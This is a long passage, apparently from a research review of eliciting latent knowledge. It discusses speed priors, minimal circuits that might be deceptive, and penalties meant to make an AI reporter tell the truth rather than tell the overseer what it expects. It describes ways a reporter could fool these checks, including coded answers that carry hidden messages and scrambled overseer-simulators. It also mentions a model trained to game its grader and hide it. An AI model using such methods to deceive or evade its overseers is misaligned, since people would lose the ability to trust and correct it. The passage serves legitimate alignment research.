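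The translator can reuse the predictor's inference, while an equally accurate simulator would have to redo that inference from the footage. A larger predictor may make harder inferences, so the translator's advantage might keep growing with the predictor. The complexity penalty did not give the translator a growing advantage.

### Questions that are hard for only one reporter

The counterexample is a training set whose questions need only easy inference. If the simulator can do all of that inference exactly, the amount of computation it needs is fixed again, and a large enough predictor makes the translator slower than the simulator. This could happen even if exact inference is infeasible in general, as Christiano and colleagues think it is because the world contains many problems that get exponentially harder as they grow. The simulator only has to do well on the training questions, and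 the overseer must have been able to answer those.

Adding very hard questions does not necessarily favor truthful reporting. Suppose the camera shows a page of encrypted text and someone asks what it says. The simulator can't decrypt it. The predictor can't either, so the translator has no decrypted text to look up, and both reporters fail.

To favor the translator, a training set would need questions that meet several conditions:

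- The overseer can label them correctly, perhaps by taking much longer than usual or by knowing how someone staged the scene.
- The predictor has already worked out the answer.
- The simulator would need a great deal of computation to reach the same answer from the footage.
- Translation saves more time than any other change to the simulator would.

One of ARC's other examples comes closer to meeting these conditions. A person hacks the camera through a software flaw, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look normal, so it must have identified the flaw. If the hacker supplies the label, it will be correct, but a simulator would have to find the flaw itself. Even here, a simulator might learn to recognize common flaws on sight, which would take less computation than learning to translate.

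The last condition is the hardest to meet, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1 percent of the training questions are hard. A full simulator does all the inference it needs, while a limited one stops after a billion operations and gets the hard questions wrong. A mixed reporter simulates the overseer on easy questions and translates on hard ones. Assume it can tell them apart with almost no computation.

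| Reporter | Easy question (billion operations) | Hard question (billion operations) | Average (billion operations) | Training errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulator | 1 | 50,000 | 501 | None |
| Hasty simulator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Translator | 100 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Mixed reporter | 1 | 100 | 2 | None |

The translator is five times as fast as the full simulator on average, but the mixed reporter is 50 times as fast as the translator and makes no errors in training. It would still miss a well-hidden theft, because the footage would look ordinary and the reporter would treat the question as easy. The mixed reporter would lose its speed advantage only if nearly every training question were hard for a simulator. ARC had no good general method for writing such questions, and suggested that highly skilled people devise them case by case.

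### Balancing speed against length

Hubinger was more skeptical than ARC, partly because a strong enough speed penalty favors a lookup table over both reporters. Looking up an answer in a table of a million training questions takes only about 20 comparisons, but the table is useless for a new question. Ruling out the table requires a penalty on length as well, and the translator may be much longer than the simulator. Hubinger had found many extra penalties that helped the translator more than the simulator, but none that worked without a simplicity penalty.

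The translator can still get the best score if computation is weighted suitably against length. Suppose training accepts only reporters that answer every training question correctly, which rules out the hasty simulator. Let a reporter's score be its length in bits plus *w* bits for every billion operations it averages per question, so lower scores are better. As in earlier examples, the translator is 8 million bits long and the full simulator is 5.15 million. The mixed reporter is 13.15 million bits long, and the table is 100 million but takes almost no time to run.

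The translator then beats the full simulator if *w* is above about 7,100, the mixed reporter if *w* is below about 52,500, and the table if *w* is below 920,000. A developer who set *w* to 20,000 would therefore get the translator. But if the translator took more than about 26 million bits, no value of *w* would let it beat all three. This supports Hubinger's point that a speed penalty cannot be a full solution if the translator can be arbitrarily long, although the penalty does let the translator win at a wider range of sizes.

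Developers would not know these numbers, so they could not calculate the right balance. ARC advised training many reporters with different penalties and distrusting a plan if any of them reports tampering. If a reporter fits the training labels but then raises an alarm that no person would have raised, it is probably not simulating a person. This reasoning fails if training has rewarded any reporter for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the others.

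The result also depends on whether the penalty applies to average or worst-case running time. Colognese prefers the average as a defense against models that secretly pursue their own goals. Under a worst-case penalty, such a model could scheme without increasing its penalty on any task that needed less than the maximum computation. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), also about deceptive models, defines speed by the number of steps on an average input.

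Worst-case computation may be the better measure for choosing between reporters. In the table above, the mixed reporter and the translator both take at most 100 billion operations, but the mixed reporter is longer, so the translator beats it at every value of *w*. The full simulator's worst case is 500 times the translator's. A cap on computation would have a similar effect. However, a single question that took the translator 50 trillion operations would raise its worst case to the full simulator's, so a worst-case penalty depends heavily on the hardest question in the training set.

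### What a speed prior costs

A speed prior might also produce less useful models. In Hubinger's example, a model learns to predict how balls bounce in a box. If each ball hits only its neighbors during training, a fast model will check only those pairs for collisions. With 1,000 balls, checking every pair takes 499,500 comparisons, while checking each ball against ten neighbors takes at most 10,000. The shortcut fails once the balls start to mix. A simplicity prior would favor the rule that checks every pair, because a rule that covers only neighbors takes longer to state.

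More varied training data would reduce this problem, since a model that saw the balls mix would have to handle distant collisions. But a speed penalty could also damage the translator. If no training question depended on testing whether the diamond was a fake, the translator might save time by skipping that test and checking only for a diamond-shaped object on the pedestal.

Some experimental evidence suggests that selecting for small networks hurts performance. In a pattern called double descent, a network's error on new data often falls as developers enlarge it, rises to a peak near the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then falls again. If the fastest network that fits the training data is the one with the fewest parameters, a speed prior selects a network near the peak.

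Measuring speed by depth, the number of operations that must happen one after another, might avoid this. Networks with very different ratios of depth to width can perform about equally well, so penalizing depth might not hurt performance much. But it would also favor the translator less, because a shallow but very wide simulator could test many explanations of the footage at once.

The evidence from nature is also mixed. Quantum mechanics is compact to state but takes a lot of computation to simulate, which suggests that a simplicity prior describes fundamental physics better. Brains have a lot of memory but do serial computation slowly, so they may be closer to what a speed prior would select, and they can clearly do complex tasks. Neither fact is strong evidence about reporters. Hubinger expected some bias toward speed to make models safer overall, but thought there was a reasonable chance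 it would also make them less competitive.

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of this debate, cautions that many of the arguments lack formal proofs and may not apply directly to neural networks. Running time alone also does not define a prior over programs. Infinitely many programs stop within any given number of steps, because a program can contain any amount of code that it never reaches, so their probabilities can't add up to one unless the prior also takes program length into account.

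Penalizing circuit size spares developers from having to choose a balance between speed and length, because a circuit with few gates, or elementary operations, is short to describe and takes little computation to run. The mixed reporter would need the gates of both its parts, and the lookup table would need gates for every entry. Hubinger knew of no reason why the particular balance in circuit size would favor the translator, and of no strong reason why it would not.

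### Whether the smallest circuit can have its own goals

A minimal circuit for a task performs it to a given standard with the fewest possible gates. Christiano's *Open question* (2018) asks whether such a circuit could be a "daemon", a program with its own goals that makes good predictions because they serve those goals. A daemon might start giving false predictions if circumstances changed.

Christiano suspected that a minimal circuit could not be a daemon, because a daemon uses some of its gates to work out whether it should predict well. Replacing those gates with a fixed "yes" would make the circuit smaller, and it would then always try to predict well.

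The natural way to prove this is to show how to build the smaller circuit from any given daemon. But the daemon's parts might be tangled together, or even cryptographically scrambled, in which case no efficient procedure could work out which gates to remove. A smaller circuit might still exist, but the proof would have to show that it does without giving an efficient way to construct it. Christiano also lacked a precise definition of a daemon. He thought the question was worth studying mainly for the concepts it might produce, because almost all realistic training strongly favors simplicity.

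Hubinger argued for the opposite answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). Consider *n* tasks, such as classifying images after seeing a set of labeled examples, and suppose that the smallest circuit that does well on them trains a new model for each task and then runs it. Suppose also that on one task the model it finds is deceptive. Hubinger combined the tasks into a single task that starts by picking one of them at random, with equal probability, and stays with it to the end. If V<sub>*i*</sub>(π) is the expected reward of a policy π on task *i*, its expected reward on the combined task is

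V(π) = (V<sub>1</sub>(π) + … + V<sub>*n*</sub>(π)) / *n*.

The reward on the combined task is the average reward over the separate tasks, so the same circuit is minimal for the combined task, and it still produces the deceptive model when that one task comes up. The fastest search may not find the model that runs fastest. It will probably find a simple model, since simple models are easiest to find, and simple models may be deceptive.

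The argument assumes that the smallest circuit for the tasks is one that trains a new model. A commenter asked why a minimal circuit would not have the right policies built in. Hubinger expected a lookup table to need fewer gates than a learning algorithm when there were few tasks, but more once there were enough of them. Even then, a collection of good shortcuts might need fewer gates than a learning algorithm. Another commenter noticed that the proof does not use the assumption about search or any property of deception. It shows only that if a minimal circuit for a set of tasks has some bad property on one of them, a minimal circuit for a single task can have it too. The assumption about search is there to make it plausible that the circuit for the set has the bad property.

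*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* identifies the central problem as "forwarding", which means ensuring that a fast search itself looks for fast models. The earlier attempts it reviews ran into difficulties. Christiano found Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing but suggested a possible way around it. Suppose a model trains an inner model and passes the inner model's forecast to an overseer. The overseer cannot check the forecast but can see how the model produced it. If the overseer knows that a search with a speed penalty would have found a more trustworthy inner model, they will prefer that model's forecast whenever the two disagree. Training would then reward models that apply the penalty internally. This requires a penalized search that works about as well as an ordinary one, and Christiano thought it totally unclear whether the idea could succeed.

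### From hidden goals to overseer simulators

The argument for deleting a daemon's reasoning does not apply to ARC's overseer simulator. A daemon already makes good predictions, so removing its reasoning about whether to make them leaves a useful circuit. The simulator contains no translator, so removing gates from it would break it without producing a truthful reporter.

The argument applies to a reporter that first translates and then replaces the true answer with what the overseer would believe, because dropping the replacement step would save gates. But it is not a reason to prefer a translator to a simulator that never works out the truth, which is the comparison that matters in ARC's example.

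Hubinger's construction carries over more easily because it works for any property. Suppose the smallest circuit that answers questions on many subjects does so by learning a separate reporter for each subject. If one of those reporters simulates the overseer, so does the circuit. The type of reporter it learns may then depend on which is easier to find, so despite the penalty on gates, it could learn a simulator if that is simpler than the translator.

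In early 2024 Hubinger called the choice between translator and simulator a much more tractable problem than deception. He had once thought that a preference for small circuits might rule out deceptive models, but no longer did.

### Crediting the translator for the predictor's gates

In 2022, Hubinger and Kate Woolverton proposed a way to favor the translator. They start with a prior that halves a reporter's weight for every gate and require the reporter's answers to be consistent with one another. They then credit the reporter for narrowing down the predictor, much as ARC's specificity penalty does, but count gates instead of bits.

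Let *c* be the number of gates in a circuit, *R* the reporter and *M* the real predictor. Let *M*′ be the smallest predictor with which the reporter would still answer the training questions correctly. The score to minimize is approximately

*c*(*R*) + *c*(*M*) − *c*(*M*′).

The translator relies on details throughout the real predictor, so in the simplest analysis *M*′ is as large as *M* and the last two terms cancel. A simulator needs at most the predictor's model of people, *H*. Writing *T* for the translator and *S* for the simulator, the translator wins if

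*c*(*T*) < *c*(*S*) + *c*(*M*) − *c*(*H*).

This would make Christiano's hoped-for bound much more useful. Suppose the predictor has 10 trillion gates and the translator has 0.1 percent as many, or 10 billion. The simulator and the model of people have 1 billion each. If only gate count is penalized, the simulator's penalty is 9 billion lower than the translator's. The new terms raise the simulator's penalty to 10 trillion and leave the translator's at 10 billion.

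The proposal also defeats the simulator that memorizes the predictor. A copy of the predictor may take few bits to store, but checking each of its gates takes at least one gate in the reporter and makes *M*′ one gate larger, so the simulator gains nothing overall. As with ARC's penalty, using the full probability calculation in training instead of the size of *M*′ closes the loophole of checking only the predictor's length.

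Hubinger and Woolverton could not rule out a cleverer check that identifies the predictor from the results of a few computations. Such a check would need fewer gates than the part of the predictor it checks, but more bits to describe. Otherwise "the smallest predictor that passes this check" would be a shorter description of the predictor, contradicting their assumption that training has already found the simplest predictor that fits the data.

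A more serious difficulty arises when the translator is small compared with the predictor, as in the example above. A fake predictor could simulate the overseer's answers and then translate them backwards into the variables that the translator reads. If backward translation takes as many gates as forward translation, the fake predictor has 1 + 1 + 10 = 12 billion gates. It answers the training questions correctly when attached to the translator, so the translator's score rises from 10 billion to 9,998 billion. The translator still scores better, but only by 2 billion gates.

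Hubinger and Woolverton noticed this possibility and assumed that translation takes about the same number of gates in each direction. That assumption seems doubtful, because a translator may have to recognize a diamond in any of its possible atomic arrangements, while the fake predictor only has to produce one. If backward translation took 7 billion gates instead of 10 billion, the translator would score 10,001 billion and the penalty would favor the simulator.

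They had another argument for the translator in this case. If a reporter's accuracy depends on how much computation goes into its inference, a simulator as accurate as the translator would need about as many gates as the predictor, because it cannot reuse the predictor's inference. A penalty on gate count alone would then favor the translator. But the argument requires training questions hard enough to need all that inference, which ARC's original proposal also required. They left how to implement the prior for another time.

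### Recovering a translator from a dishonest reporter

Christiano and colleagues did not need the fastest reporter to be entirely honest. They would be happy if it contained a direct translator as a useful part, even if it sometimes gave other answers. The mixed reporter would meet this goal. It simulates the overseer on easy questions and would miss a well-hidden theft, but training would have had to find a translator for the hard ones. ARC thought the hardest part of the problem was finding any task for which direct translation is the solution.

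If developers knew which shortcuts the reporter used, they could extract the translator:

1. They build in the shortcuts, which in this example are the rule for spotting easy questions and the simulator that answers them.
2. They train a separate component to handle the remaining questions, with the speed penalty applied to the whole system.
3. They remove the shortcuts and use the new component on every question.

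In the earlier example, a simulator would take 50,000 billion operations to answer each hard question and a translator would take 100 billion, so the penalty would favor a translator in the second step. The new component would also have to work on easy questions, where it had received no training. A component that had learned to translate only a few kinds of hard case might fail on them.

In practice, developers would not know the shortcuts, because these would depend on the predictor, the overseer and the training data. ARC hoped to avoid needing to know them by using imitative generalization, a method that searches for information to help a person do a task, rather than training a network to do the task directly. A person with AI assistance would try to answer the training questions correctly while using little computation. Training would find information that helped them do this, which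 might include shortcuts and a dictionary for the predictor's variables. Developers would then ask the same person to use the dictionary to answer truthfully, regardless of how much computation this took.

ARC thought it plausible, though less than 50 percent likely, that better penalties could make a typical bad reporter use direct translation internally. It was most hopeful about combining speed penalties with consistency checks that make simulation require more computation. Imitative generalization would then have to find useful information at least as well as ordinary training does. Knowing what people already believe might make the search easier, but the information would have to be in a form people could use, which may take more work than building it directly into a network. This could be especially difficult in the case that worries ARC most, where the predictor's variables do not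 resemble concepts at all.

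## Whether constraining how the reporter uses the predictor helps

The simulator needs little from the predictor besides the predicted footage, while the translator needs the variables that represent what happens in the room. Several proposals are meant to exploit this difference by limiting what the reporter reads, or how its answers may depend on what it reads. One is in the ARC report, and most of the others came from ARC's 2022 prize contest.

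### Reading the predictor early

The predictor computes the second part of the video last, since no further computation is needed after that. Christiano and colleagues thought it suspicious for a reporter to depend on this part, because a translator can often answer before the video is complete, as in the example of the ripped screen. To favor reporters that answer early, they proposed letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) to read, and penalizing it for all the computation needed to produce them. In an ordinary neural network, this resembles attaching a reporter to every layer and preferring the ones attached to earlier layers.

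On its own, the penalty would favor a reporter that reads only the predictor's inputs, which carry no penalty, and redoes the predictor's work. So the reporter's own computation must also be penalized. ARC's pseudocode uses a single penalty for both. It gives the reporter the first part of the video, the action sequence, and the random numbers from which the predictor generates one possible history, and penalizes every step the reporter takes from there. Using a variable that comes late in the predictor's computation then adds a larger penalty, because the reporter has to compute whatever leads up to it.

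The counterexample is a case where the overseer's belief is settled before the truth is. A robber plans to steal the diamond, but first tampers with the camera so that it will keep showing the diamond whatever happens. The robber is competent enough to leave no clue, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. When the predictor has computed the tampering but nothing later, it is already certain that the overseer will think the diamond is safe, but still unclear whether the robber will take it. Suppose a reporter stops as soon as it can establish *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that the overseer will believe so. It will answer yes at this point, before the predictor reaches the theft.

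A large predictor makes this kind of shortcut more attractive. If one more variable takes a great deal of computation, even a small chance of avoiding that computation justifies a long search for an argument that the answer is already settled.

Training will produce the shortcut only if it helps on the training set, where the labels are correct, but it can help there even when there is no robbery. Suppose the predictor takes 10 billion operations to finish the footage. After 3 billion, it has computed that the lights will fail and stay off until the video ends. After 7 billion, it has computed that a trusted cleaner, alone in the dark, leaves the diamond where it is. The overseer sees nothing suspicious and correctly answers that the diamond is still there. An ordinary simulator answers after 10 billion operations, a translator after 7 billion, and a simulator with the shortcut after 3 billion.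 Developers could try to leave such cases out of the training set, but they would need to know when the predictor computes each fact.

The nearest experiment is in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which used language models that answer truthfully when the context mentions Alice but make mistakes on hard questions when it mentions Bob. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations, on easy questions in Alice's contexts. Probes on the earliest informative layer recovered the truth to a significant extent on hard questions in Bob's contexts. This is mildly encouraging about how early the truth becomes readable, but the researchers picked the layer themselves, so the experiment does not show that a penalty would lead a reporter to it.

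### Reading fewer variables

Several contestants proposed penalizing a reporter for the number of activations it reads. Locating the diamond might take only a few variables, whereas simulating someone who watches the video seems to require the whole video. In a related version, another network tries to reconstruct the video from the activations the reporter reads, and the reporter is penalized if the reconstruction succeeds.

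ARC replied with a counterexample that has the same structure as the one about the robber who tampers with the camera. If the reporter can choose which activations to read as it goes along, it will sometimes need fewer of them to determine what the overseer will believe than to determine what is true. For example, one variable might indicate that someone has replaced the live feed with an old recording. The reporter could predict from that variable alone that the overseer will see a diamond, although no network could reconstruct the footage from it.

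Developers could instead fix in advance which activations the reporter may read for each question. If the predictor simulates the Game of Life, these might be the cells around the location in question. But another predictor might keep a list of statements in its own internal language, and where it stores a fact might depend on which other facts it stored first. A reporter that could read only fixed parts of such a predictor couldn't answer most questions.

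Other contestants proposed training a great many reporters, each on a random subset of the activations, hoping that some subsets would permit translation but not simulation. ARC objects that if simulation needs far fewer activations, nearly every subset that permits translation may permit simulation too. Suppose each subset keeps a random half of the activations, translation needs ten particular ones, and any of 100 separate groups of three is enough to simulate what the overseer will believe. About one subset in 1,000 then permits translation. Only about one in 630,000 is missing at least one activation from every group of three, so almost all the subsets that permit translation also permit simulation.

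The result in this example depends mostly on redundancy. With a single group of three, seven-eighths of the subsets that permit translation would rule out simulation. Footage from several cameras is highly redundant, so ARC's assumption seems reasonable for the SmartVault, but it would be less reasonable if the overseer's belief depended on one faint clue.

### Compressing the predictor's state

A separate model could also compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed state must contain enough information to answer a large set of questions. Developers would either make the compressed state as small as possible or penalize the compressor if another network could reconstruct the footage from it. A reporter could then still answer truthfully, but it might lack the details it needs to predict what the overseer will believe.

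Unfortunately, the compressor can simulate the overseer. It can calculate how likely the overseer would consider each possible set of answers, and give the most likely sets the shortest codes. The ideal code for something with probability *p* takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. If the overseer is 99.9 percent sure that the diamond is safe, recording that takes almost no space, while recording a theft takes about ten bits. A code built on the overseer's beliefs reproduces the overseer's mistakes. It also takes less space than anything a translator could use, because it discards everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to the overseer.

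ARC was not sure that any compressor could do this in practice. For 100 yes-or-no questions there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible sets of answers, and the most naive method has to go through all of them. Approximations that need little computation exist in some settings, but ARC treated their existence here as a further pessimistic assumption about the world. It expected the best compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others, like the mixed reporter that speed penalties can favor.

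### Making small changes to the predictor's state

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter's answers should be continuous. Imagine a robber who puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond still there, and then takes the diamond. In a series of otherwise identical attempts, the robber takes one second to put up the screen, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. The first nine attempts show up on camera, but the tenth takes about two milliseconds and fits between two frames of the video. The translator's answers about the ninth and tenth attempts are nearly the same, because nearly the same thing happens. The simulator reports a theft in each of the first nine attempts, then abruptly reports that the diamond is safe in the tenth.

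A penalty on sudden changes in the reporter's answers would favor the translator here if developers could measure how much the world had changed. Comparing the predictor's activations fails to measure this for some predictors. If a predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting "not" barely alters its state but reverses the meaning, so the translator's answers jump as well. Training the predictor to use a more continuous representation does not clearly help, because small changes in the world can also have large effects, as when a slight change in a ball's momentum puts it somewhere completely different a few seconds later. ARC had not found any definition of continuity under which the translator reliably did better than the simulator.

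Demski's prize-winning proposal was to use the reporter to define causal interventions, which are deliberate changes to the predictor's state:

1. A person questions the reporter about some situation and chooses an answer to change. For example, they might ask what would follow if the diamond were gone.
2. An algorithm finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
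3. The predictor recomputes everything downstream of the change.
4. The person asks further questions and judges whether the new answers are plausible.

With a translator, the change removes the diamond, and the recomputed footage shows an empty pedestal. With an ordinary simulator, the smallest change may be to the footage itself. Nothing else is computed from the footage, so the rest of the predictor's account stays the same, and the mismatch might reveal that the reporter is a simulator.

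This works best if each answer depends on a fixed set of variables, which ARC does not expect in general. Otherwise, a reporter can pass the test with a more elaborate simulation of the overseer. The reporter checks one part of the predictor's state, which ARC calls the signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates the overseer as usual. If something has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of a hypothetical, and gives the answers of a person who is looking at the footage and imagining that hypothetical. Altering the signal is a much smaller change than removing a diamond in a physically plausible way, so the algorithm will alter the signal, and the answers will pass every plausibility check.

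### Growing the reporter along with the predictor

Another proposal is to penalize changes to the reporter during training. Developers would train a series of gradually more complex predictors, each with its own reporter, and keep each reporter close to the one before. If translation is the easiest strategy for the simplest predictor, the first reporter will be a translator. Updating it slightly should then take fewer bits than replacing it with a simulator. According to ARC, many machine-learning researchers similarly believe that in ordinary training, a model that is honest early on will stay honest because preserving honesty takes only small updates.

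This could fail if the predictor acquires a second, fundamentally different way of making predictions. In the Game of Life, for example, a predictor that reasons about gliders might start to simulate cells as well, and average the two forecasts. Even if the cell-based forecast has a weight of only 1 percent at first, the translator needs a new set of rules to read it. Suppose those rules take 8 million bits and a simulator takes 5.15 million. Adding a simulator for the new part is then the smaller update. The reporter would translate or simulate depending on how the predictor represented a fact, and it would simulate more as the new method gained weight.

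A predictor might need its own translator between cells and gliders, which the reporter could reuse. ARC replies that the predictor may do better to use those bits to improve the new method. This reply seems less certain than the rest of the argument, since a predictor that uses both methods on one scene has to make them agree.

### Making reports useful to a second AI

The largest family of prize-winning proposals rewards a reporter if its answers help another AI. In the most common version, the second AI uses the answers to guess the predictor's activations. In others, it forecasts future observations, tampers with sensors, or defends them. The reward is meant to favor a translator, because its answers summarize what the predictor has worked out, while a simulator's answers add no information beyond the footage.

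A reporter can be useful without being truthful, however, by using its answers as a code. If there are eight equally good ways to phrase an answer, the choice among them can carry three bits. The reporter can also encode information in its answers to questions that the overseer cannot check. If the diamond is safe in 99 percent of cases, a truthful answer carries only 0.08 bits on average, while a coded answer can carry a full bit. ARC believed that such channels are essentially always available, so it gave proposals that did nothing about them only an honorable mention.

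Better versions of the proposal strip out differences in wording, allow only a few possible answers, and require the answers to be consistent with one another. The reporter can then hide its message only by choosing among whole possible worlds that fit the footage, which may take far more computation. In ARC's simplest example of how it could still succeed, the reporter puts the message in details about the far side of the moon, which nothing else constrains. Developers could avoid such irrelevant questions, but whenever the overseer thinks tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant questions open, including whether tampering occurred, and the reporter can use those answers to encode its message. ARC was unsure about the further pessimistic assumption that an efficient code of this kind exists.

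Making the reporter useful to a person instead would be worse. The simulator already has access to the predicted video, and its answers describe a world that works the way people expect, so they would help a person forecast the video better than true answers would.

A related idea is to make the predictor itself rely on honest reports. Partway through its work, the predictor would pass its translated state to a model that reasons as people do, then use the result. A simulator would gain nothing from this, because it would already have done all the reasoning that the human-like model could do. But the predictor could instead describe a fictional room containing a computer that runs whatever calculation the predictor needs. The human-like model would then mostly be computing what the computer will display, and its beliefs would have almost no connection to the real vault.

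### What happened when researchers trained such reporters

Few researchers have tested structural penalties on trained networks outside this family. Within it, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested a setup close to the most common version in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both copies got a warm start on text summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's model, and were then trained to make the reconstruction accurate, with an added penalty to keep the descriptions readable. The reconstructions captured a share of about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variation in activations after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

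The researchers tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling the points in them or translating them into French. These changes should have made reconstruction much worse if the wording carried a secret message, but they made it only slightly worse, and the difference did not grow over training. Some early runs without the warm start degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction improved, which is roughly the failure in ARC's counterexample. The researchers thought their own method would probably end the same way under enough optimization.

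The descriptions contained real information about the model. In one test, an AI agent had to investigate a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in its grading system and to conceal that it was doing so. Agents given the descriptions were able to discover this without access to the model's training data. Yet many specific claims in the descriptions were false, and the rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. Removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but only on average.

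*How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives a clearer reason for doubt. It describes such a system trained on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a warm start on false summaries that Claude was asked to write. A second model judged only 0.7 percent of the finished system's claims plausible, yet the system captured 0.68 of the variation, compared with 0.70 for one with a normal warm start. Training did not make the normal system more truthful either, as its share of plausible claims fell from 21 percent to 7.6 percent.

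This can be explained without a secret code. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and most of the useful information may be there. With only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes how the text ends, the system still reached 0.67. The false claims may also carry information, since they could differ from text to text in ways that the second model learns to recognize. Either way, a summary can earn most of the reward with a few accurate details while everything else in it is wrong. The experiment used one small model and a modest training set, but the result is evidence against the idea that usefulness alone selects for truth.

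*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test by Anurin in which a different model's reconstructor could still use the descriptions. Switching reconstructors erased roughly 20 to 60 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning. The descriptions therefore seem to be mostly ordinary language rather than a private code, though part of what they contain can be fully used only by their own reconstructor.

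A describer might also ignore the activation and guess from the text the model was reading, much as the overseer simulator relies on the footage. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with three versions of a model, each trained to conceal a different word. Given the same text, the describer produced three different answers, and it named another version's word at no more than 2.8 percent of positions. It must therefore have used the activation and not just the text, but this does not show that its other claims are true.

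Two more papers question whether reconstruction is the right test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the test does not rely on the explanation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that how much the reconstruction changes when a claim is reversed does not match, in practice, how sensitive the model itself is to the reversal. None of these experiments used an overseer's labels or compared a translator with an overseer simulator, so they test the reward for usefulness more directly than they test ARC's problem.

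### Penalizing a model of the overseer

A simulator has to contain a model of the overseer, so developers could look for such a model in the reporter and penalize the reporter if they find it. One contestant, who called this "mind-blindness", proposed training one network to predict how people explain their answers, and another to predict the first network's activations from the reporter's. Developers would penalize the reporter whenever the second network's predictions were accurate. Other contestants proposed measuring how much the reporter would have to be altered before it predicted human behavior well, or looking for structural similarities between the reporter and a known model of people.

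All of these constraints need a way to distinguish modeling people from answering correctly, because the two give the same answers on the training set, where people are correct. Developers could test whether the reporter makes predictions that a truthful reporter wouldn't need, such as what people say when they are unsure or how confident they are.

ARC's counterexample is a scrambled simulator. It still gives the overseer's answers, but other networks cannot easily extract its model of the overseer or adapt it to other tasks. Cryptographers study a very strong form of scrambling, indistinguishability obfuscation, which would leave a program usable for almost nothing except running it as it is. ARC thought much simpler forms would be enough here. Unscrambling the simulator could be harder than learning a model of people from scratch, and then access to the reporter would not help the detector.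 The same scrambling defeats a stricter specificity penalty, which penalizes reporters that developers could easily *convert* into ones that work with many predictors.

Most of the counterexamples in this section have the same form. A penalty makes the plain simulator score badly, so the breaker adds something to the simulator that satisfies the penalty, such as a stopping rule, a code or a layer of scrambling. If |*S*| is the length of the simulator, |*D*| the length of the addition and |*T*| the length of the translator, the disguised simulator is still shorter when

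|*S*| + |*D*| < |*T*|.

A simulator of 5.15 million bits can add a disguise of up to 2.85 million bits without becoming longer than a translator of 8 million. If a larger predictor makes the translator 80 million bits long, the disguise can take almost 75 million. A similar comparison applies to running time. So if simulation takes far fewer bits or much less time than translation, as ARC supposes in its scaling argument, none of these penalties is safe unless the bits or time needed for the disguise grow at the same rate.

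The same inequality suggests that the penalties might be worth having when the translator is only slightly longer than the undisguised simulator, because even a modest penalty could then decide the outcome. If the translator takes 5.2 million bits, any disguise longer than 50,000 bits makes the translator the shorter option. Training also has to find the disguise, and the inequality does not measure how hard that is. Gradient descent may get little reward for partial progress toward a scrambled simulator, though a simulator that starts out plain could become harder to detect in small steps.

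Experiments could test whether these penalties help. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides suitable tasks, in which several imperfect measurements usually match the truth and a method has to detect when they don't. Researchers could train reporters on these tasks with and without each penalty, and count how often the reporters detect tampering that the measurements don't reveal.

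### Using many reporters at once

Some contestants suggested training many reporters on different data or from different random starting points and keeping those that agree with the rest. This can help only if some of the reporters are translators. If training favors simulators, most reporters will be simulators, and selecting for agreement will favor them further.

ARC's practical advice is to train many reporters with different penalties and heed an alarm from any of them. ARC thought this would capture most of the value if even one of the reporters was a translator, so it makes sense to include penalties that work only sometimes. A sparsity penalty might produce a translator for one predictor and a continuity penalty for another, and developers would not have to know which had worked.

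Using several reporters produces more false alarms. If each of 20 reporters wrongly reports tampering in 1 percent of safe plans, and their errors are independent, at least one will object to about 18 percent of safe plans. Some penalties would make false alarms much more common, because a reporter that earns its reward by varying its answers, or by passing coded messages to a second AI, may report tampering for reasons unrelated to the diamond. Developers would have to leave that reporter out or discount its alarms.

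If none of the 20 reporters reports a theft, that is also weaker evidence than it seems. The penalties differ, but most fail when simulation takes much less computation than translation. If this is true of a given predictor, all 20 reporters may be simulators and miss the same theft.

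## Whether the overseer can be made too costly to simulate

Developers could also make the overseer harder to simulate, without changing the reporter. If predicting the overseer's answers took more bits or more computation than translating, an ordinary preference for short or fast reporters would favor the translator.

### Labels from the person who planned the tampering

Christiano and colleagues first change who writes the labels. A trusted person operates the vault's controls, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what really happened. The operator knows what the plan was meant to do, so the labels stay correct even when everyone watching gets it wrong.

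Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. A watcher thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and decides that nobody touched the camera. A watcher who checks three flaws at random will include the right one only 3 percent of the time, so a reporter that copies this watcher will mislabel nearly all such cases.

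The counterexample is a simulator that does more thorough inference in the same human model and checks all 100 flaws. That model can represent the plan, since the watcher would have understood it if the operator had explained it. Perfect inference isn't feasible, but the simulator only has to do as well as the predictor. If the predictor misses the flaw, the translator gets the label wrong too, so no training example gives the translator an advantage in accuracy. However, the simulator has to check about 33 times as many flaws as the watcher, which could count against it under a penalty on computation.

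This simulator fails when the vault's AI uses an attack that no person could have thought of. In ARC's example, the AI exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. To predict the operator's label, the simulator might model an operator who discovered the attack by accident and is as surprised as anyone watching. ARC concedes that this is not the most likely explanation. A more likely one could be worse, for example that someone has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI now makes the decisions.

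### Labels from people with AI help

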